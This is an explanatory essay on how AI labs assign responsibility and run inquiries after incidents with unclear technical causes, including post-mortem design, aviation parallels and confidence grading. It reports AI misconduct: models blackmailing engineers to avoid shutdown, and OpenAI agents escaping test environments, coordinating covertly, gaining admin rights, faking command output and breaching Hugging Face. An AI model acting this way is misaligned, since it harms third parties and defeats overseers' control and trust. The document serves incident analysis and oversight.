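# Responsibility and discipline inside AI labs after incidents whose technical cause is unclear

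## What has to be decided after an incident, and why the cause may stay unknown

AI labs are companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like other employers, they sometimes have to decide whether an employee should be held responsible for something that went wrong at work. This is harder than usual for AI labs because nobody writes a large model's behaviour line by line. The model learns from a huge body of text, and engineers then shape it further by rewarding some of its answers over others. An incident is an event in which an AI system, or work on one, caused harm or broke a limit that the developer had set. After an incident, the developer may know exactly what the system did but not have established why.

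Within days of an incident, managers must decide whether the engineer who ran the system keeps her access, who may restart the work, and whether anyone goes on leave in the meantime. Explaining a model's behaviour takes longer, so these decisions cannot wait for an explanation. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release was complete on a Friday, staff could see by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong, and they began restoring the old version on Monday. At the end of that week, the company could still offer only an "early assessment" of the cause.

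Anthropic took about a year to publish an explanation for a more troubling case. In 2025 its researchers reported that AI models from across the industry, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues published an explanation for Anthropic's own Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*, but they described the cause they had identified as only "largely responsible".

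The number of cases slows investigations further. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Some happened in tests that staff had built to provoke misbehaviour, and most presumably raise no question about anyone's job, but somebody has to read the records to find out which ones do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had been slower than it would have liked and spoke of "petabytes of agent activity logs" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*).

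### Three questions about cause

People who ask what caused an incident may want to know how the harm happened, why the model tended to act that way, or why the organisation did not prevent it or catch it in time. Each question needs different evidence, so a lab can have a firm answer to one and no useful answer to another.

Investigators can often reconstruct the sequence of events that led to the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information they would need for an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser: the instructions it received, the pages and files it read, its written reasoning, its actions, and the time of each. All of this depends on someone having kept the logs. Many developers keep them only briefly to save money or protect users' privacy. In 2025 Anthropic's default period was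 30 days, and some business customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. The written reasoning can record a false assumption or an open plan to cheat, but according to the same paper, it does not always match the process that produced the action.

Why the model tended to act that way is mostly a question about its training, and that question is the most likely to go unanswered.

Investigators can usually learn much of why an organisation failed to stop an incident from ordinary evidence about people, meetings and tests. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI was tentative about the training but definite about the review, since it could establish what happened there without a theory of the model. Its standard tests had looked good and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, but it had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt"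 slightly off. The company released it anyway, and later called that "the wrong call".

The same division appears in accounts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used records to date its agents' actions, but wrote only that it "believes" one behaviour grew out of training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concession that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, agreed to examine only the agents' conduct.

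A lab that uses an existing scheme for its inquiry should check that the scheme covers all three questions. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (training and design), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors (visible faults in how the agent interpreted a situation or acted on it). Suppose a web page with hidden instructions leads an agent to send private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, the missing input filter is a system factor, and the agent's failure to distinguish the page's instructions from its user's is a cognitive error. The scheme has no separate heading for supervision and review, although the aviation system that partly inspired it has one level for organisational influences and another for unsafe supervision.

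### Why a model's behaviour is hard to trace to its training

One difficulty is that many changes go into a model together. OpenAI tests numerous small adjustments one at a time and then combines them into an update. In the GPT-4o update each change "had looked beneficial individually", but the company suspected that together they had weakened the main reward signal, the score that had been limiting flattery. A new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made things worse, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The model's memory of past conversations also increased flattery in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not say how much each factor contributed.

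A lab can sometimes trace a model's behaviour to its cause. From November 2025, OpenAI's staff noticed that its models were mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and in 76.2% of the datasets that staff checked, its reward scored answers that mentioned the creatures higher than answers that did not. The pattern then spread to conversations where users had not selected the personality. The search still took months, and the next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before staff found the cause. This search was also about as easy as they get, because a computer can count how often a word appears, while an inquiry into deception or an unauthorised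 intrusion has no such convenient marker.

Chance is another difficulty. Training starts from random values and takes its data in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Changing the seed makes the same recipe produce a somewhat different model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes experiments that repeated a short round of further training five times for each model, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model could score either 0.73 or 0.82 on a test of harmful answers.

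Other work is more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty full training runs and found them highly consistent, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models with different seeds diverge partway through training, and that larger models converge again faster while smaller ones never do. Chance may therefore matter less in larger models. But this is weak evidence about an incident at a lab, because the models in *PolyPythias* are tiny compared with a lab's main products, and these comparisons concern general performance and word predictions, while an inquiry usually starts from a single rare act.

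The most direct way to test a suspected ingredient is to retrain the model without it, keep everything else the same, and repeat with several seeds to avoid mistaking chance for an effect. For a large model, even one such run is usually too expensive. Researchers therefore use cheaper substitutes, and Kutasov and colleagues show how much these can reveal. They started with three possible explanations for the blackmail. The training in good conduct might have accidentally rewarded it. The behavior might have spilled over from training in other skills. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about rogue AIs.

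The researchers favoured the explanation that Claude's safety training had a gap. At the time, nearly all of that training had consisted of plain conversation, without the tools the model had in the blackmail tests. To test this, they trained existing models further on different material. Examples in which the assistant only declined similar temptations cut the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%, while examples in which it also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3%. Invented stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Behaviour kept improving during the later reward-based training, which counts against both rival explanations.

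This is respectable evidence, but much of it concerns what fixes the fault, and a fix can work even if its absence was not the original cause. The evidence also gives a manager little to act on. A gap in the training material is something no one put there, and leaving it may have been reasonable, since according to the paper the chat-based data had been enough while people used the models mostly for chat.

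### Four kinds of uncertainty

"We don't know the cause" can mean at least four things, and it matters a good deal which of them a lab is facing.

- **Unknown mechanism:** nobody can say how the training and the situation together produced the act.
- **Unknown share:** the contributing factors are known, but not how much each of them mattered.
- **Unknown person:** nobody can establish who made or approved the relevant choice, perhaps because several teams merged their work or an approval was never written down.
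- **Unknown counterfactual:** nobody can tell whether different conduct would have prevented the harm.

Whether a lab can judge the decisions behind an incident does not depend only on how well it understands the technical cause. OpenAI did not know how much each change in the GPT-4o update contributed to the model's behaviour, but users would not have encountered that behaviour if the company had held the update back. One can therefore judge the decision to release it without a full technical explanation. When OpenAI's models overused the word "goblin", staff eventually found the mechanism, but it is much less clear that anyone should have acted sooner. They had measured a 175% rise in the word after the release of GPT-5.1, and at the time it did not look especially alarming.

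An unknown mechanism is often the least important of the four unknowns for judging a person, since nobody could have acted on knowledge that nobody had. If a lab does not know whose actions were involved, it has no fair basis for singling anyone out. If it does not know whether the harm would have happened anyway, it cannot honestly tell an employee that her conduct led to the harm, though it may still be able to tell her that the conduct was careless.

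### Four senses of responsibility

That last distinction depends on which meaning of "responsible" is intended. *Causal responsibility* means that a person's act or omission contributed to the outcome. *Role responsibility* is the duty, attached to a job, to look after something, explain its condition and help put it right. *Culpability* is how much blame a person deserves for their conduct. *Legal liability* means that a person can face a legal consequence, such as an order to pay compensation.

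In an invented case, an engineer named Dana maintains the closed environment where her lab tests new models. On Monday she widens its network access to install a piece of software, and her team lead approves the change. On Thursday a model under test copies files to a stranger's server. The network also had an older opening, and the traffic records that would show which opening the model used have expired, so no one can show that Dana's change made any difference.

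Dana has role responsibility whether or not the files caused the incident. The environment is hers, so she owes her colleagues an explanation and help with the repair. Her causal responsibility is unproven and will probably stay that way. She has little or no culpability, because she asked for approval, got it and had no warning. Under a just culture, a policy that tolerates honest error and punishes only recklessness or intent, she would not be disciplined. Legal liability may fall on the company instead, since the server's owner could have a claim against it even if Dana owes nothing.

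If Dana had skipped an approval that she knew the change needed, she would be culpable for skipping it, although her link to the harm would be just as uncertain. If she did get the approval, and the missing records turn up and show that the files left through her opening, then she helped to cause the harm but is still not to blame. Much of the unfairness in real cases probably comes from confusing these senses of responsibility, as when people conclude that Dana caused the harm because the environment was hers, and that she is at fault because she caused it.

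### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Dana's case is simple because it involves one engineer and one change, whereas a real model passes through dozens of teams. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described a similar problem in government, which he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to say that any one of them is morally responsible for the result.

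Thompson defended personal responsibility, which he based on two tests: whether the person's conduct was a cause of the outcome, and whether it was voluntary. He thought that the two familiar alternatives, holding the person at the top responsible for everything and holding the whole group responsible together, both distort the idea of responsibility. An engineer might contest the first test by saying that a colleague would have made the same change anyway, or the second by saying that nobody had told her about the older opening, so she didn't know what she was choosing. An inquiry then has to decide whether the excuse removes her responsibility, reduces it or does neither.

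Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, object that philosophers have been "too quick" to find shortfalls in individual responsibility. Their targets are Thompson's problem and a stronger claim by the philosopher Philip Pettit, that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. They attribute these conclusions largely to a faulty method. Their objection applies in a lab when nobody seems responsible for an incident but several people may each be responsible for part of it. For example, one person may have opened the network, another ignored an alert, and a third set a deadline that left no time for review. The objection helps less when an investigator cannot find out who did what, because careful analysis cannot replace a missing record.

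Machines that learn raise a further worry, even if a single person built the whole system. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) observed that we traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. He argued that the maker of a learning machine can in principle no longer predict its behaviour, and so cannot fairly be held responsible or liable for it. He also thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic, so nobody would be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

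The weak point in Matthias's argument is the step from prediction to responsibility, because a person can be to blame for a risk without foreseeing the particular event. Someone who gives a model wide network access, knowing that models sometimes behave unpredictably, can be to blame without knowing which server it will reach. On this view, the unpredictability is itself a known hazard, and people are responsible for how they handle it. Matthias's argument keeps much of its strength for harms of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. Porter's doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), is about such harms, and its central question leaves open whether anyone is responsible for them.

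Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are several responsibility gaps, and they reject some philosophers' view that the problem is a false one. They distinguish culpability from moral accountability (explaining one's conduct to those it affected), public accountability (answering to citizens or their institutions) and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). If they are right, a lab can conclude that nobody deserves blame for what a model did and still require someone to explain it and someone to make a repeat less likely.

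## Setting up the inquiry and keeping it apart from discipline

To explain an incident, a lab needs records that still exist and staff who are willing to talk. It can lose both within days.

### The first steps

The first job is to save the evidence. In Dana's case the traffic records had expired before anyone looked for them, and an AI agent can also damage the records itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents had been coordinating on an improvised message board. Agents had gained administrator rights over the servers that hosted it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so agents could have altered or deleted messages before the copy was made. METR thought this unlikely but could not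 rule it out. It also found that agents had faked some of the output their commands appeared to produce in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

A lab should therefore copy its logs to storage that neither the agent nor the team running it can change, and record who made the copy and when. It should also save the exact version of the model, with its instructions, its tools and a record of which safety filters were on, because investigators may need to run that version. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that had carried out most of the attack, and closed it to researchers. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from querying the model. An isolated copy, available for approved tests, would have kept the model secure and let METR query it.

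Staff messages matter as much as machine logs, because approvals and early warnings are often in chat threads. The lab should switch off automatic deletion for everyone whose work the inquiry may cover, and ask them not to delete anything themselves.

Next, someone senior has to set out in writing which dates and systems the inquiry will cover, and which of the three questions about cause it will try to answer. The start date needs the most care, because an inquiry that starts on the day of the harm will miss earlier decisions to widen a model's access or ignore an alert. A better start date is the earliest known warning or the last time someone approved the setup, whichever came first. Someone also needs the authority to move the date back, because investigators often find an even earlier warning.

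The lead investigator should be someone who did not run the affected work and does not report to anyone who did. The people who ran it still have to help, because often nobody else can interpret the logs, but the investigator should decide which records to pull. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later, broader search for any agent that had used the main message board produced 1,196. Anyone who read only the first set could not tell how many agents had stayed out of the attack, because a search for signs of intrusion mostly finds agents that took part.

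Before the first interview, staff need to know what the lab may do with their answers. An honest notice to Dana might read: "We want to find out how the files left the network. Your manager will not see the notes of this interview, and our report will identify people by role, not name. If we see signs that someone knowingly broke a rule or hid evidence, we will stop and pass that question to another team. We cannot promise to keep these notes from a court or a regulator." The last sentence matters because staff who later discover that the company promised more than it could deliver are unlikely to believe the next notice, though companies will be tempted to leave it out.

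### What a blameless post-mortem does

Software companies already have a method for learning from failures, the blameless post-mortem, which assigns no fault to individuals. John Allspaw described it in 2012 on the engineering blog of Etsy, the online marketplace where he worked, and later reposted the text on his own blog, Kitchen Soap (2013). Engineers who contributed to an accident should be able to say, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they expected and assumed. Allspaw argues that an engineer who expects a reprimand leaves out details, so managers know less about how people really do the work, and the same failure happens again, perhaps to someone else.

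Etsy's (2016) guide for the people who lead these meetings describes an engineer, Phil, who apologised for a nine-minute outage and said he supposed he just hadn't been paying attention. His colleagues were ready to write "engineer error" in the report, but the facilitator asked him to go through the release step by step. Eight automated tests had failed, and the results page used a small italic font in which an 8 looked like a 0. Most people in the room misread it too. Phil's apology was sincere, but it was poor evidence of the cause. If his colleagues had accepted it, the next engineer would have used the same confusing page.

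Google set out more formal rules in *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. The chapter advises teams to decide in advance which events require a review, such as lost data, a slow recovery or a failure of monitoring. Anyone with a stake in an event can also ask for one. The people writing the review identify contributing causes "without indicting any individual or team" and assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Senior engineers then check whether the team saved the key data, assessed the impact fully, looked deep enough for causes and chose suitable repairs. After that, the team shares the review as widely as is useful.

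The example that Medrano Llama (2022) reproduces from Google's template opens with the date, authors, status, a short summary, the impact and the root causes. It describes a 66-minute outage of a Shakespeare search service and attributes it to exceptionally high load combined with a software fault. A line for root causes suits an outage like that, but after an incident with an AI model, an author who has to fill it in may write down a guess. Etsy's guide warns that the urge to name a root cause is "seductive". A lab could replace the root-cause line with one line for known contributing factors and another for what is still unknown.

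Neither Allspaw nor Google explains what a company should do when the assumption of good intentions turns out to be false. Allspaw asks whether engineers get "off the hook" and answers first no, then "Well, maybe", and finally that they are responsible for helping to make the company safer. He accepts that a line exists between appropriate and inappropriate behaviour and wants the people closest to the work to say where it is. He does not say who decides that someone has crossed it, on what evidence, or what happens next.

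His account of why accidents happen has a similar gap. Following the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, he writes that people have accidents because they believe the harm is impossible, the harm is unconnected to what they are doing, or the result they want is well worth the risk. But someone with the last belief has seen a risk and taken it, which a just culture might well treat as reckless.

Both texts also grew out of outages, where much of the damage falls on the company and its users. If an AI lab's model breaks into an outside company's servers, that company may reasonably want more than an assurance that everyone meant well. Google credits its post-mortems with fewer outages, but the chapter gives no figures to support this.

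### Why learning and discipline get in each other's way

Suppose Dana did skip the approval. She would help the learning inquiry most by admitting it on the first day, so that her colleagues could check the gap this left. But if her manager can read the inquiry's notes and use them at a hearing, she has given the evidence against herself, and a colleague who kept quiet is better off. Dana and everyone who heard what happened to her will say less next time.

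An unclear technical cause makes this problem worse because the inquiry depends much more on what people remember and are willing to say. One person's silence does little harm when investigators can tell from the logs exactly what happened. Staff also cannot tell which admissions are safe. An engineer who mentions a small change to a reward signal cannot know whether researchers will decide six months later that it was the main cause.

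Mixing the inquiry with discipline also harms the disciplinary process. An employee who may lose her job should know the accusation and have a chance to answer it. A post-mortem offers her neither, because it accuses nobody. If the lab dismisses Dana because of what she said in her post-mortem interview, it has questioned her without the protections of a hearing. Dana could also quote the post-mortem in her defence, even though the investigators assumed from the start that she acted reasonably and never tested whether she did.

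### Three designs

With full separation, one team runs the learning inquiry and another handles discipline. The disciplinary team works from the raw records and its own interviews, and never sees what staff told the learning team. This protects candour best, but it is slow and staff have to give their account twice. A small lab may not have enough people who understand the system and were not involved in the incident. The learning team may also hear about serious misconduct after promising not to pass on what staff say.

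A referral threshold avoids that last problem. The lab starts with a single learning inquiry, and if the investigator finds signs of specified conduct, she stops that line of questioning and refers it to a disciplinary team, along with the raw records but not the interview notes. The lab has to write the threshold before any incident and limit it to intent to harm, hiding or destroying evidence, and knowingly bypassing a control. "Serious carelessness" would be a bad threshold, since almost any mistake can look seriously careless after a bad outcome. Even with a good threshold, the investigator has to form some view of people's conduct to apply it, so her inquiry is not entirely blameless, and staff will choose their words carefully when a question comes near the threshold.

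A company that expects to be sued may prefer to have its lawyers run the whole inquiry. In the United States, legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege can cover what employees tell their company's lawyers during an internal investigation. But the privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it and give an employee's statements to a prosecutor, or rely on them to dismiss the employee. Lawyers who interview staff therefore usually begin by explaining that they represent the company and not the employee.

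Privilege covers what people said to the lawyers, but the other side can still obtain the underlying facts and the ordinary logs. A lawyer's involvement doesn't always protect a technical report either. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach to customers who were suing it. The bank's lawyers had overseen the work, but the court thought the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. A company that wants to keep a report privileged also has to limit who reads it, so the engineers who could prevent a repeat may never see the findings.

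For most labs, a referral threshold is probably the most workable design, provided the interview notes actually stay with the learning team. Full separation is justified when it is clear from the start that someone may lose their job. Lawyers should advise in either case and may need to run their own inquiry into liability, but a lab that leaves the only investigation to them is likely to learn less.

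### How aviation separates the two

International aviation rules separate accident investigation from blame. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. Clause 3.1, as quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and states that its purpose is not "to apportion blame or liability". ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2000) states that any judicial or administrative proceedings about blame must be separate from the safety investigation.

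The United States supports this with a rule about evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and issues a report that includes their probable cause. According to eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, litigants may not use any part of that report in a suit for damages arising from the accident. Courts can apply this rule strictly. In a case involving Olympic Air, described in Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, one side argued that factual information from a Board investigation is admissible, but the judge struck out the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

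The protection applies to suits for damages, and its wording does not mention criminal trials or an employer's disciplinary hearing. It covers the Board's reports but not a company's own, so an AI lab that adopts aviation's language of blamelessness does not get the same legal protection.

Even in aviation, safety investigation is not fully separate from punishment. Annex 13 restricts the release of investigation records, such as witness statements, but a national authority may release them if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Police can also collect their own evidence. In December 2024, a Jeju Air jet crashed in South Korea, killing 179 people. The Straits Times' *South Korea police raid transport ministry, Korea Airports Corp again* reports that by August 2026 police had booked 45 people on suspicion of negligence and other charges. They had repeatedly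 searched the transport ministry, and had also searched the airport operator and a regional aviation office. The searches targeted the organisations under suspicion, not the accident investigators, but anyone at those organisations who speaks frankly to a safety investigator has to expect police to read the same files.

Inside a lab, information from the inquiry usually leaks into the disciplinary process in ordinary ways. A manager may attend the post-mortem and later sit on the disciplinary panel, or the whole company may have access to the post-mortem document. A rule about notes can't make the manager forget what he heard, so the lab has to keep him out of one of the two meetings.

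### Bringing in outside investigators

A lab that investigates itself has a conflict of interest, which outsiders can reduce if the lab gives them enough freedom. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the process METR wants. Companies would log incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also test the effect of removing parts of that data. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower first inquiries to establish basic facts sooner.

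METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was one of these narrower inquiries. OpenAI commissioned it, and on 29 July the two agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. OpenAI added the question of whether the test had contributed, and set the period to be reviewed, which Redwood Research gives as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the review as covering 7 to 13 July.

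These terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI had investigated properly. They also excluded the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July and their use of message boards during training since May. For questions about staff, the start date may be the most important limit. Drawing on OpenAI's own report, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May and neither stopped the work nor told anyone senior. METR had no mandate to ask whether that was reasonable given what the team knew, which is a question for an inquiry into supervision.

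Within those limits, METR got substantial access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the three investigators back twice, for six days in all, and they spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the reading. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose.

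OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement. METR kept the right to say whether the cuts mattered, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions "except where explicitly noted". METR also admitted that its investigators knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, although they stood by their conclusions. A contract cannot fully remove this pressure on investigators who depend on being invited back.

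OpenAI staff also disagreed about METR's access. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a researcher whom OpenAI assigned to work with METR and later dismissed on grounds he disputes, worried that METR would see too little.

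Terms can vary even between the same organisations. When METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also took part in a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, which they made public in October. The Journal reported that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut. Unlike readers of the Hugging Face report, readers of the pilot summary do not have METR's word on whether anything important is missing.

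The Hugging Face report is therefore useful evidence about what the agents did, but it contains almost nothing about whether any employee was at fault. A lab that wants an independent review of its staff's decisions has to ask for one. The request should preferably come from the board, because the executives who would otherwise set the review's terms may have made some of those decisions.

### Signs of a badly set-up inquiry

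Some faults in an inquiry's setup are visible before it has found anything. For example, the period under review might start with the harm, even though people already know of earlier warnings. The person who approved the risky work might also approve the inquiry's scope. Staff might learn how the company may use their statements only after making them. Managers might suspend someone before anyone has stopped the logs from expiring.

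If the report attributes the incident to one person's inattention, a reader should check whether anyone asked how colleagues would have acted if they had seen the same screen. If it describes decisions without the staff's reasons for them, outsiders cannot judge whether those decisions were sensible. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's own report on Hugging Face contained essentially no reasoning by employees, and Forlini noted that it also left out the specific prompt researchers had given the agents. A company may have decent motives for leaving such gaps in its public account, such as shielding junior staff, but it should not then cite that account as proof that its people did nothing wrong.

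## Stating what caused the incident and how sure the finding is

Most people who rely on a finding about cause will never read the evidence for it. A manager may use it to decide whether an engineer keeps her job, and a lawyer may quote it in court. If investigators write that Dana's network change "led to" the incident when they only know that it came first, she will have trouble correcting that claim later. So investigators have to explain in the finding itself how they know what they claim and what remains uncertain.

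To reach a finding about the cause of an incident and state how sure it is, a lab can build a timeline, list what may have contributed, test each item as far as possible, rate its confidence in each, and record what nobody could test.

### Records and the timeline

A timeline should record when each event happened, when someone on the staff first noticed it, and whom they told. An investigator reading logs in August may find an event from May that nobody noticed at the time. If the timeline gives only the May date, readers will assume that everyone knew about the event then.

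In their framework, Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep the agent's own logs and the inputs and outputs of every other component, including filters and any second model that checks the first. Developers would also record the exact version of the system, its settings, and a change log for each new version that covers the training data, feedback and surrounding code. For each tool, they would record what the agent tried to do with it, how it got access, which errors came back, and what state the tool was in before, during and after. They would keep all this for a default period and extend that period once someone opens an investigation. For riskier uses, such as agents that help people with financial decisions, they could keep it longer from the start. A lab should also record who approved each change, because an inquiry into conduct will need that information and the framework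 does not include it.

One of Ezell and colleagues' examples shows why so much detail is necessary. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a malicious email extract private data without the user doing anything. From public information, they could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions hidden in the email, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. Telling these two faults apart would take the model's logs and written reasoning.

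### Listing what may have contributed

Investigators can list possible factors at three levels: the system, the task and the organisation. The first two match Ezell and colleagues' system and contextual factors, and the third covers reviews, warnings, staffing and deadlines. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between system and task is not always clear. A badly designed reward signal, for instance, is part of the system but also defines the task. They advise putting a factor wherever it suggests the most useful repair, which seems sensible as long as nobody counts it twice.

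Ezell and colleagues' category of cognitive errors is less useful at this stage, because a finding such as "the agent put the wrong goal first" mostly describes the behaviour that needs explaining. They also attribute such errors to the system and its context.

Each entry should name something that could have been different. "Weak oversight" is too vague to test, whereas investigators can check "nobody told the security lead about Monday's alert" against the records.

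### Testing each factor

One test is to replay the incident by running the same version of the model on the same task, with the same tools, in a sealed copy of the original environment. A model's behavior varies by chance from run to run, so a few replays prove little. If a model does something in 3% of runs, there is a 54% chance that it won't do it in any of twenty replays.

A stronger test is to remove one factor, keep everything else the same and count again. Even this can mislead when two factors are each enough to produce the harm. In Dana's case, investigators could close the opening she made and find that the model still got out through the older one. That would show that her change was not necessary for an escape, but not which opening the model used on the day.

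When the model is no longer available, investigators may have to compare past runs that had the suspected factor with past runs that didn't. This takes few resources, but the runs may also differ in other ways.

### Grading confidence

The framework has no scale for confidence. A lab could use a simple one that ties each grade to the evidence behind it:

| Grade | What the investigators need |
|---|---|
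| Established | They changed this factor alone and the behaviour changed repeatedly, or complete records document every step |
| Probable | Several kinds of evidence agree and the main alternatives fit worse, but nobody has removed the factor |
| Possible | The factor fits the evidence, but so do rival explanations |
| Not established | The evidence is missing or conflicting, so they cannot say either way |

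Ruling out a cause requires its own evidence, so "not established" does not mean "ruled out". Each claim in an inquiry also gets its own grade, so a lab might establish that staff missed a warning while still not knowing why the model acted as it did.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone in closed test environments, but some of them got out, exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. An internal research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

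OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, along with a shorter blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give enough detail to build a timeline that separates what the agents did from what people knew.

| Date | What the agents did | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team observed instances of both |
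| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over an internal service | An alert went off on 27 June. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Caused the service to fail | Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, found the administrator access, made repairs and rebuilt the service |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
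| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no detection in this period |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led staff to stop the tests. They found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July and promised a technical report in the coming weeks.

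The start date of this timeline is uncertain. OpenAI's narrative begins on 8 May, but a table at the end of the technical report lists a file that agents wrote to the internal service on 20 April.

There is a more important gap in July. The responders of 27 June had already worked out that agents were using the service as a message board, and others in the company knew about the board in late May. Yet according to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Neither document explains how the information got lost or gives the reasons for the advice on 27 June. Without those reasons, nobody can judge whether the advice was blameworthy.

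The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should" have. "Should" is a judgement about what staff ought to have done. A lab that has not finished reviewing its staff's decisions, as OpenAI had not, would do better to write "could", which claims only that an earlier response was possible.

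### How strong OpenAI's causal claims are

Some of OpenAI's claims rest on measurements. Agents joined the message board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer about a task. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly as it went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly flat, but the serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. These counts are good evidence that the behaviour grew during training, but they do not show why, because OpenAI reported no comparison run without the suspected cause.

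The nearest thing to a removal test was an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate "can drop over 100x" with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. This supports the view that the missing safeguards mattered. But OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

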